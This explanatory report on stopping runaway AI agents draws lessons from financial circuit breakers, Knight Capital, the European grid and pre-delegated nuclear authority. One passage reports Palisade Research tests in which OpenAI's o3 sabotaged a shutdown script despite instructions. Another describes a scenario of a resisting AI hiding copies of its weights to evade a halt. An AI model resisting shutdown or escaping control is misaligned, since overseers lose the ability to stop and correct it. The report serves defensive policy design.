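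In early 2026, after companies and local governments had rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, Chinese central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's cyber emergency team warned that the agent could misread an instruction and delete important data. The regulators could act quickly because they were giving orders to state-controlled bodies. A foreign government could not count on the same speed, and would still need an agreement with Beijing on whom to call and what to expect.

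Promises made in advance can also lapse. Twenty companies from several countries promised in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues counted eight that had not done so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve a collective problem. A government would be similarly tempted to abandon a protocol whenever it feared that the other parties would not keep to it.

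### What exercises have found

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran a crisis simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants played American agencies, including the State Department and the CIA, and foreign governments, including China's. They began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Later reports in the simulation pointed to foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses and the possibility that China had built artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across most tasks.

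The teams struggled to verify the intelligence, coordinate between agencies and choose a proportionate response. The organisers concluded that existing ways of handling crises may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all.

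*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and had to recommend a response. RAND ran the scenario four times. Repeating an exercise can separate the difficulties that recur from those that depend on who is playing.

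*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an earlier workshop that tested whether AI would speed up such meetings. The workshop gave technology and regional experts an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan and an imaginary AI adviser. The experts wanted to know how the adviser had reached its recommendations before they would rely on them, so it became one more source of advice to question. They also found it harder to tell what China intended when they did not know whether a person or a machine had chosen China's moves.

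Chivvis and Kavanagh cite a separate experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg. Participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. If officials react the same way, they may be less reassured by "our system malfunctioned" than by "our officer made a mistake". Governments would have to agree beforehand on what evidence should accompany such a message.

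Role-play is good at exposing gaps in emergency plans. If none of the players knows which agency can order a shutdown, the real agencies may not know either. Role-play is a poor guide to how often a crisis will happen or how it will end, because the organisers choose the scenario and the players risk nothing by being bold. It also does not show how much time a protocol saves. To measure that, organisers could give the same scenario to several groups, half with a written protocol, and time each group from the first alert to the first action.

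### When the event does not match the script

Huang's doubt is reasonable, since a plan written for runaway payment agents may be useless against a stolen model. Central banks had designed the swap lines for a banking crisis, but the lines still worked in 2020, when the cause was a disease, because they addressed a shortage of dollars, which different causes can produce. The Arcadia team followed the same principle when it left intent out of its criteria. Officials can rarely establish intent in the first hours, and the international health rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

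Gomez and colleagues point out that triggers based on effects work when people understand how causes lead to harm, but may miss a new kind of AI failure that fits no existing category, such as pricing systems that learn to collude. The three immediate triggers partly fill this gap, because a developer's inability to shut down its system counts as a trigger regardless of what the system is doing.

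No protocol will fit every emergency, but having one can still help people improvise. In March 2020, central banks without a swap line were selling American government bonds to raise dollars, and foreign official holdings of these bonds fell by nearly $150 billion that month. On 31 March, the Federal Reserve created a facility that let these central banks borrow dollars against their bonds instead of selling them. Choi and colleagues attribute the speed to expertise that the Federal Reserve and some foreign central banks had already built up. Governments that had practised even a narrow AI protocol would at least have working contacts when they needed a different protocol.

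### Staying just below the trigger

Publishing a trigger lets attackers see how much they can do without setting off a response. If the protocol applies at one million failed payments an hour, a hostile group can hold its agents to 900,000. States already behave this way in cyberspace. Many announce which actions they consider unacceptable, and Chatham House observes that some continue operations below those thresholds. A company may have a similar motive to describe an incident as slightly too small to report.

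The objection that attackers will stay just below a published trigger doesn't apply to accidents, since a faulty agent isn't trying to avoid the trigger. Even against an adversary, the trigger limits the harm somewhat, because an attacker who stays below it has to do less damage. Keeping the threshold secret would make evasion harder, but it would also remove much of the protocol's value, because other governments could no longer predict when they would have to act. A compromise is to publish the kinds of event that count and let officials act on a smaller event when they see signs of evasion.

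Gomez and colleagues' question about patterns is a more systematic defence. If several incidents share a cause, such as the same model or the same attacker, and fall within a set period, officials add up the harm and compare the total with the threshold. Three attacks that each caused 900,000 failed payments would then count as one that caused 2.7 million. But this works only if somebody detects all three. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found one Russian influence campaign that no developer's systems had shown any sign of.

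## Automatic halts and the lessons of the 2010 flash crash

Even with a standing protocol, the response in the invented payments case takes 11.5 hours, including eight for engineers to notice and trace the fault. An automatic halt, triggered by a measurement instead of a person, could cut off the agents within minutes, without anyone needing to know what was wrong or who was responsible. Stock exchanges have long used such halts, called *circuit breakers*, in markets full of fast software. Tang cited the flash crash of 2010 to show how far an AI crisis could outpace diplomacy. Supporters of automatic halts also cite it, because prices turned around just after a five-second pause.

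### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors were already worried about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 per cent. Waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The article summarises the report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

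At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The company set its program to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, describes the feedback loop this created. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If other programs react by trading rapidly with one another and volume rises to 30,000, the program then sells 2,700, although no new buyers have arrived. The program sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, when the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

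| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up; the price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders exchange 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
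| 2:45:28 | Waiting orders to buy are down to $58 million, and the exchange's computer pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling, by now in a rising market |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares have largely recovered |

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, had installed the pause to stop chain reactions. Many investors leave *stop orders*, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. If such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, the exchange's computer stops trading for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*. The price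 fell too quickly for any official to react. Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of CME's parent company, told senators that it had fallen 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause.

The pause covered E-mini futures but not shares, many of which kept falling. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, dropped from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges cancelled them after the close. The market-wide circuit breakers of the time did not trigger, because their lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall and it no longer applied that late in the day.

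Trading firms' own automatic pauses made the 2010 flash crash worse. Each pause protected its firm from trading on prices that might be wrong, but when many firms withdrew together, hardly any buyers remained. AI companies that each installed their own halts could cause the same problem if their customers depended on one another's services.

### What caused the crash, and what ended it

Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They identified 16 high-frequency traders and found that their buying and selling was related to the price in the same way during the crash as before it. Together, the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb an order for 75,000. The crash could therefore have happened without any program malfunctioning.

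Five years later, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, with *spoofing*, or placing orders he meant to cancel to mislead other traders. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. In the civil case, a court found that his program's orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all waiting orders to sell E-minis before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, according to Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation*. He received a year of home detention after helping the government identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

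The guilty plea shows that Sarao manipulated the market, but not that he caused the crash. In another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the waiting orders millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no relationship to later price movements. They concluded that the unsettled market and the fund company's sale were enough to explain the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty after they wrote the paper, but his plea does not affect their statistical result.

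It is less clear what ended the crash. The regulators credited the pause with giving people and programs time to reassess. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in a major share fund were arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The pause may have made their return possible without being enough to cause it. The regulators did not consider data delays the main cause of the crash, and nobody can test whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

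However much the trading pause helped, it did not depend on anyone knowing the cause of the crash, which experts still disagreed about years later. The main attraction of an automatic halt in an AI emergency is likewise that attribution and much of the verification can wait until the system has stopped.

### Today's two mechanisms

The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the agency introduced trial halts for individual shares in June 2010 and approved the two mechanisms American markets use now in 2012. One halts the whole market, and the other keeps each share's price within a permitted band.

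| | Whole market | Individual share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | S&P 500 compared with the previous day's close | Share price compared with its average over the previous five minutes |
| Threshold | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent | Usually 5 per cent up or down for large companies and 10 per cent for others |
| Result | 15 minutes' halt at 7 or 13 per cent; closure for the day at 20 per cent | Up to 15 seconds at the edge of the band, then a five-minute pause |

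After 3:25 p.m., only the 20 per cent threshold stops the market, according to Webull's *Circuit Breaker*. Market-wide halts cover trading outside the exchanges, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020) points out, so traders cannot take their orders elsewhere.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the past five minutes, giving a band of $95 to $105. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to $95, a 15-second period begins. If traders buy or cancel all the orders at that price during this period, trading continues. Otherwise it stops for five minutes. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the committee that runs the system, describes this sequence. The 15-second wait keeps a momentary mistake from halting trading. According to NYSE, the bands were originally twice as wide during the first 15 and last 25 minutes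 of the day, when prices normally swing more. Regulators later dropped the wider bands at the opening.

### How halts have performed

The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. They triggered 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Four-fifths of such products had no halts.

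The market-wide halt, by contrast, did not trigger when it arguably should have. The largest fund that follows the S&P 500 fell 7.8 per cent, but the official index fell only 5.2 per cent, less than the 7 per cent threshold. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* explains that many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning, and the index used Friday's closing prices for them. If half of an index is down 10 per cent and the other half still shows Friday's prices, the index appears to be down only 5 per cent.

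Restarting also went badly, and rules meant to prevent a collapse delayed the recovery. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, an article from the investment funds' trade association ICI, reports that exchanges had no common procedure for reopening a share and that some shares halted again within a minute. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60 per cent of the halts came while prices were recovering from their lows. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* describes how one exchange also limited the price at which shares could reopen, which left many orders unmatched and slowed the rebound.

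China introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day. It hit them again on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

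The American halts did better in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time triggering a 15-minute halt, after which trading resumed. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later judged that the halts had worked as intended, although its members were assessing their own system. On the first three of those days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, by as much as five percentage points on 16 March. A halt can interrupt a panic or a feedback loop, but the pandemic gave investors a real reason to sell, which a 15-minute halt could not remove.

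### The magnet effect

A halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop. For example, a trader might have to sell her shares today when the market is down 6 per cent and she expects a halt at 7 per cent. If she waits, she may be unable to sell, so she sells now. If thousands of people reason the same way, their sales push the market to 7 per cent. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model how a circuit breaker could bring sales forward in this way and make a halt more likely.

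China's experience fits the theory. On 7 January, prices went from 5 to 7 per cent down within a minute or two of trading resuming, and anyone who did not sell in that time would have to wait until the next day. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, including weak manufacturing figures and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. A similar episode occurred in the United States on 27 October 1997, when trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after a half-hour halt and prices fell far enough by 3:30 to close the market for the day.

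Statistical studies of the magnet effect have produced mixed results. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) examined Taiwan's daily price limits and found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration near the lower one. This fits the theory poorly, since panic selling should show up most clearly near the lower limit. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction and then resumed trading.

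Differences in how halts are designed probably explain some of this disagreement. Traders have little reason to rush if a pause lasts a few minutes and ends in an orderly auction. They have much more reason to rush if the next threshold is close and would shut them out for the day. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart, while the first two American ones are six points apart.

For AI, the magnet effect depends on whether anyone can anticipate the halt and gain by acting first. A faulty agent has no such motive, but its customers might hurry to submit their remaining work if they saw usage nearing a limit. An AI provider could reduce that incentive by keeping halts short and saving unfinished jobs. This is only an inference from markets, because no one has yet measured such a rush among users of AI agents.

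### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million because of its own software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new orders switched it on. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of its own, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes.

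The trial halts for individual shares were already in force, but they paused trading in only a handful of those stocks because they were triggered by how fast a share's price moved, not by how much one firm was trading. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent the orders, so trading continued after the account passed it.

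Knight's staff made the loss worse. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When engineers responded, they suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the old function to start up on those as well.

Knight resembles the invented payments case more closely than the flash crash does. One company installed a faulty update, and its programs did damage through accounts they were authorized to use. A halt tied to the firm's own exposure, such as one that stops all orders once unwanted holdings exceed $2 million, could have limited the loss to a small fraction of what it was. European rules for algorithmic trading now require investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their outstanding orders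 at once, though a person may still have to decide to use it.

### Europe's electricity grid on 8 January 2021

All these halts worked within one country, but those on Europe's electricity grid have worked across many. Just after 14:04 Central European Time, a protective device at a substation in Ernestinovo, Croatia, disconnected overloaded equipment. The current moved to other lines and overloaded them, and their protective devices disconnected them too. Within about 45 seconds, a grid stretching from Portugal to Turkey had split in two.

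The north-western part was suddenly short of about 6.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors. The shortage slowed the generators, so the frequency fell below its normal 50 hertz, reaching 49.74 hertz in about 15 seconds. Automatic systems then cut off about 1.7 gigawatts of demand from large customers in France and Italy, who had agreed to this in return for payment. Grids in Scandinavia and Britain automatically sent extra power. In the south-east, which had too much power, generators reduced their output. Operators brought the two frequencies close together and reconnected the grid shortly after 15:07, about an hour after the split.

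During that hour, the operators were following common technical rules that governments and grid companies had negotiated over many years, and two of the companies, in Germany and Switzerland, already had the job of coordinating the others, so nobody in a foreign ministry had to telephone anyone.

However, automatic devices also caused the split, which makes the case less favourable to automation. Each device protected its own equipment and passed the overload to its neighbours, much as the trading firms' private pauses had drained liquidity from the market in 2010. On 28 April 2025, generators on the Spanish and Portuguese grid that disconnected automatically because of high voltage made the problem worse, and automatic cuts in demand could not prevent a complete blackout.

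AI companies lack two things that helped the grid operators. Every power station on a grid can measure the same frequency at the same moment and tell from it whether there is too much power or too little, but no single measurement shows whether the world's AI agents are behaving properly. The operators also had a shared interest in restoring the grid and no reason to suspect an attack.

### What the law requires for AI

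Legal requirements for shutting down AI have so far concentrated on giving people the ability to stop a system. The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. It does not require the system to stop by itself when a measurement crosses a threshold. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the stop-button requirement along with other rules. The Act also lets the Commission ask providers of general-purpose models to restrict or withdraw them, but this too depends on a slow human decision.

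California nearly adopted a broader rule in SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies on published safety plans and incident reports instead.

Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers defined in advance and circuit breakers that developers build into AI systems. Gruetzemacher proposes halts for accidents, ranging from a company's kill switches to simultaneous shutdowns in several countries that governments would negotiate beforehand. He also wants companies to limit how many decisions their systems can make in a given time. He thinks governments could introduce such circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, because stock markets, power grids and nuclear plants already have them.

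The comparison makes the idea easier to accept, but those industries spent decades working out what to measure and how to restart. An automatic halt for AI agents would need a measurable trigger, a safe state to stop in and a rule for restarting, and it would have to cover every route the agents can use.

### Finding a trigger

In the payments case, the request rate is an obvious trigger for a halt. Suppose the agents normally send 2,000 requests a minute and the company stops them automatically if they exceed 20,000 a minute for two minutes in a row. A flood of requests that began at 02:00 would stop at 02:02, before card payments began to fail at 02:30. Detection and verification could still take eight hours without causing a missed settlement, because the banks would have the rest of the day to sort out their records.

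The real incidents of 2026 would have been harder to catch. One agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal in about an hour, and the attack on Hugging Face averaged only one action every 12 seconds. Neither was fast enough to stand out by volume alone. It might be better to trigger a halt when an agent takes a certain kind of action, such as using a password nobody had given it. But software would have to recognise such actions reliably, and users would soon stop supporting a halt that often interrupted legitimate work.

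Markets offer two further warnings about triggers. On 24 August 2015 the threshold was reasonable, but the index it was applied to was out of date. The 30-minute monitoring delay that Carlucci and colleagues identified at a typical AI company would have the same effect, because a halt cannot respond to activity that monitoring has not yet registered. At Knight, the measurement existed but was not connected to any control. An AI company that counts suspicious actions on a dashboard likewise has only a warning system unless a high count automatically cuts off the agents.

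### Stopping without doing harm

A share can stop trading for five minutes with little harm, because few people urgently need to sell it in that time. Stopping an AI agent can do more harm, because it may be partway through a task. In the invented case, the agents cancel payments and send them again, so a halt between the two steps would leave a supplier unpaid. A safe stop would therefore need to let each agent finish or reverse its current transaction and save a record of where it left off.

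The problem is more serious when people depend on the system continuously. In the earlier example of an AI service that schedules electricity, country C feared that a shutdown would cut power to its hospitals. The service would need a fallback, such as repeating the last valid schedule until human operators took over. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Act leaves each provider to work out what a "safe state" means for its own system.

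Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker should fail safe, meaning that tampering with the breaker disconnects the system. That is the right default for AI agents that chase unpaid invoices. It would be dangerous for an AI service with no fallback, because anyone who could tamper with the breaker could shut down a hospital or power grid that relied on the service.

AI providers could reduce the harm by borrowing the grid's practice of paying customers who agree to be cut off. They could decide in advance which uses of AI to stop first and give those customers a discount for accepting the risk, so nobody would need to negotiate during the emergency over who should lose service. An advertising company might take the discount, while an ambulance service would pay to be among the last cut off.

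### Covering every route

Even a well-chosen trigger does little if the activity can move elsewhere. In May 2010 the pause in Chicago stopped futures trading while shares kept falling in New York. Afterwards CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require uniform price limits and similar pauses across all connected markets. In the payments case, a bank achieves nothing by blocking one of the agents' accounts, because the agents switch to another.

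A halt works best close to the source. The company that runs the agents can stop all of them, and the cloud provider can do so if the company cannot, whereas the banks would have to act together. Halts by the company or the cloud provider don't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since thousands of people may be running copies on their own machines.

The last resort would be to shut down the networks themselves. Gruetzemacher cites Vermeer, a RAND researcher who considered shutting down the whole internet and found it particularly difficult. He argues that a partial shutdown could still disrupt a runaway system, but he expects it could keep spreading around the world.

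America's market-wide circuit breakers cover both shares and share-index futures. The SEC oversees the share markets and the CFTC the futures markets, but both agencies belong to the same national government. AI companies in different countries have no common authority. If country A's law requires a halt and country D's does not, a company can run its agents from D. Governments could close that gap only by agreeing on common rules, as Europe's governments and grid operators did for electricity. An automated response across borders therefore requires diplomacy beforehand, so the need for automation is not an argument against diplomacy.

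### Restarting

Trading in the E-mini resumed after five seconds, although nobody knew what had gone wrong. The pause was enough because the problem lay in how the programs were interacting, and stopping them gave buyers time to return. But if the payment agents restarted after five seconds, they would still be running the faulty update and would flood the banks again. Their company would first have to restore the previous version of the software.

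A restart rule for AI agents should therefore depend on a condition as well as time. Gruetzemacher suggests that systems return in a limited "safe mode", in which engineers can run checks before restoring full operation. The payments company might reconnect 1 per cent of its agents, watch them for an hour and then reconnect more. The rule would also have to apply in every country involved. Otherwise, some banks could accept the agents' requests while others rejected them, causing confusion like that of August 2015.

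Someone must also decide whether the condition holds. The company should not be the only judge, because it would lose money for as long as its agents were idle. Governments could take part at this stage, and even a slow consultation would do less damage than before the halt, because the harm would no longer be growing while they talked.

### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic halts mainly for accidents, because an AI system that deliberately resists control would adapt to them. Before a halt, it might hide pieces of its weights on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitored the news and reassembled the model when the restrictions ended. An automatic restart after 15 minutes would let such a system recover.

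An adversary could attack the halt itself. In tests that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published in May 2025, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The switch therefore has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as the cloud provider's own controls. A hostile group could also use the halt to do damage, by triggering it with a flood of fake requests to a payment system.

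Gruetzemacher generally prefers that humans decide whether to carry out the most destructive shutdowns. He makes an exception for cases where an AI system has already damaged people's ability to respond, when automatic halts with extreme thresholds might be useful even against an adversary.

There is a good case for a broader exception for small, reversible halts. An unusual amount of data leaving a company's servers could mean a fault, a thief or a model copying itself. Engineers could not tell these apart in the first minute, but closing the connection for an hour would help in all three cases. They would need to know the cause before reopening it. They could reconnect once they had fixed a fault, but after a theft or an attempted escape they would have to keep the connection closed until they had searched for copies elsewhere.

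## Authority delegated in advance and the nuclear precedent

An automatic halt is suitable when the action is small and reversible. For a larger action, such as shutting down a data centre, governments will usually want a person to decide. But the person who normally decides may be asleep, on an aircraft or cut off by the emergency. In the invented payments case, A's ministers took eight hours to find a legal power and sign an order.

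*Pre-delegated authority* lets a named subordinate decide instead. Its terms must specify who holds the authority, which acts it covers, under what conditions it applies, how long it lasts, and who reviews its use. A's parliament might have let the duty officer at its cyber agency suspend AI agents' access to payment systems if two foreign central banks reported failures traced to A. The suspension would lapse after 24 hours unless a minister renewed it, and a judge would review each use within a month. Unlike a standing protocol, this authority would not oblige the officer to act.

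The gravest decision any government has delegated in advance is the use of nuclear weapons, and historians can now read some of the American orders.

### Eisenhower's instructions

In the 1950s, American officials feared that a surprise Soviet attack would kill the president or cut his communications before he could respond. If no one else could order retaliation, one strike on Washington might prevent it, and a Soviet leader who knew this might be tempted to try.

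President Eisenhower delegated in stages the authority to use nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). In late 1956, he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In May 1957, he approved broader guidelines, and in late 1959 he approved instructions to the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

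*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) includes much of the text of the instructions. Commanders could use nuclear weapons only after a major attack, such as missiles fired at the United States or an assault on large American forces abroad, and only if they had no time or means to reach the president. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach him or his successor. Eisenhower went through the drafts himself, tightening phrases that might let a commander assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Only six or seven commanders were to read the final instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody.

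The instructions gave commanders more freedom for some acts than for others. A 1964 summary by McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, which the National Security Archive obtained, distinguishes three cases:

- Against bombers in the upper atmosphere or submarines about to fire, a commander could use nuclear weapons without consulting anyone.
- If Soviet forces attacked American forces abroad, he first had to make every effort to reach the president. If he failed, he could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory.
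- If Soviet forces attacked the United States and nobody could reach the president, the head of the Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack the Soviet Union.

Eisenhower also did not want commanders to delegate the authority without his specific approval, for instance to the general leading an army in Germany. An earlier draft from February 1957 limited any use to the size and number of weapons necessary and required an immediate report to the president, according to *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* from The President and the Bomb.

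### What worried the next two presidents

John F. Kennedy inherited the instructions in January 1961. Bundy, who had just joined the White House, warned him that a commander facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises.

In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide how to respond. The danger was plausible, since the Air Force had test-fired a long-range missile during the Cuban missile crisis. Yet in March 1964 McNamara advised President Johnson to approve an updated version of Eisenhower's advance authorisation, which Johnson understood to be basically unchanged.

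Secrecy further weakened political control. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about delegated nuclear authority. Johnson denied that any existed, and he didn't correct the record although Bundy advised him to make a statement. Voters and most of Congress therefore couldn't judge an arrangement that might have started a nuclear war.

Johnson did not change the terms until October 1968. Burr (2012) published the record of the meeting about the change in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*. Under the existing orders, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders would launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of these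 orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson's advisers unanimously proposed three changes. Commanders could strike only the country responsible, could limit the response to a small or accidental attack, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Johnson approved the changes the next day.

The dangerous terms had lasted for years, probably in part because so few people could read them. AI policy can avoid this secrecy more easily than any other part of the nuclear precedent. A government has to hide some details of its response from an attacker, but it can publish who may order an AI shutdown and on what grounds.

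It could even be unclear who held the authority. Notes from a March 1964 meeting record that power would pass to McNamara if Johnson and the vice-president were unavailable. There was no vice-president at the time, and the Speaker of the House was next in line by law.

No commander ever used their delegated authority, but this is only weak evidence that the arrangement was safe. The conditions for using it never arose, so nobody learned how a commander would have interpreted an ambiguous attack.

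### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the *always/never dilemma*. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Delegation helps with the first goal because an attacker would have to disable more people to prevent a response, but it makes the second harder because each additional person might act by mistake or without permission.

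Suppose a government is choosing who may shut down a large AI service. In a real emergency, each official has an 80 per cent chance of being reachable in time. In a false alarm, each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly ordering a shutdown. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the officials' chances are independent of one another.

| Who can order the shutdown | Real emergency, nobody acts | False alarm, somebody shuts it down |
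|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of five officials | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| Any two of five, acting together | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Letting any one of five officials order a shutdown, rather than a single official, almost eliminates missed emergencies but makes a wrongful shutdown nearly five times as likely. Requiring two of the five to agree does better than a single official on both counts, but it takes longer because a second official must respond. The improvement also depends on the officials judging independently. If all five watch the same faulty dashboard, a second official's agreement adds little. Similarly, an accidental nuclear explosion of the kind McNamara feared could have misled every commander at once.

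Governments can also separate permission to act from the ability to act. From 1962, the United States fitted nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks, so soldiers holding a weapon could not use it without a code from their superiors. Even a commander with delegated authority needed the code. With AI, different people usually have the permission and the ability. A minister may have the legal right to stop a model but no means of doing so, while an engineer at the developer could stop it in a minute but may fear losing her job for interrupting a profitable service without approval. Gruetzemacher proposes a rough equivalent of the coded lock, hardware that would make autonomous systems depend on cryptographic authorisation from people.

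### Perimeter and delegation to machines

The Soviet Union faced the same fear of a decapitating strike and built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, and their accounts differ on how much it could do by itself. In the best-supported version, it worked in four steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
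2. Sensors looked for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. The system checked whether communications with the leadership and the general staff still worked.
4. If there were explosions and no contact, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The machine determined whether the conditions were met, and the officers made the final decision. Designers had considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership did not adopt it.

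Perimeter may have improved safety by easing the pressure to launch on warning. A leader who trusted it could wait to see whether an alarm was real, because retaliation would follow even if he died. But the officers in the bunker would have had little reason to question the system, since the conditions that left the decision to them also cut them off from anyone who could correct it. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so Perimeter couldn't deter an American attack. It became widely known in the West only in 1993.

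American and Chinese leaders have endorsed a limit on delegating military decisions to machines. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower statement, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

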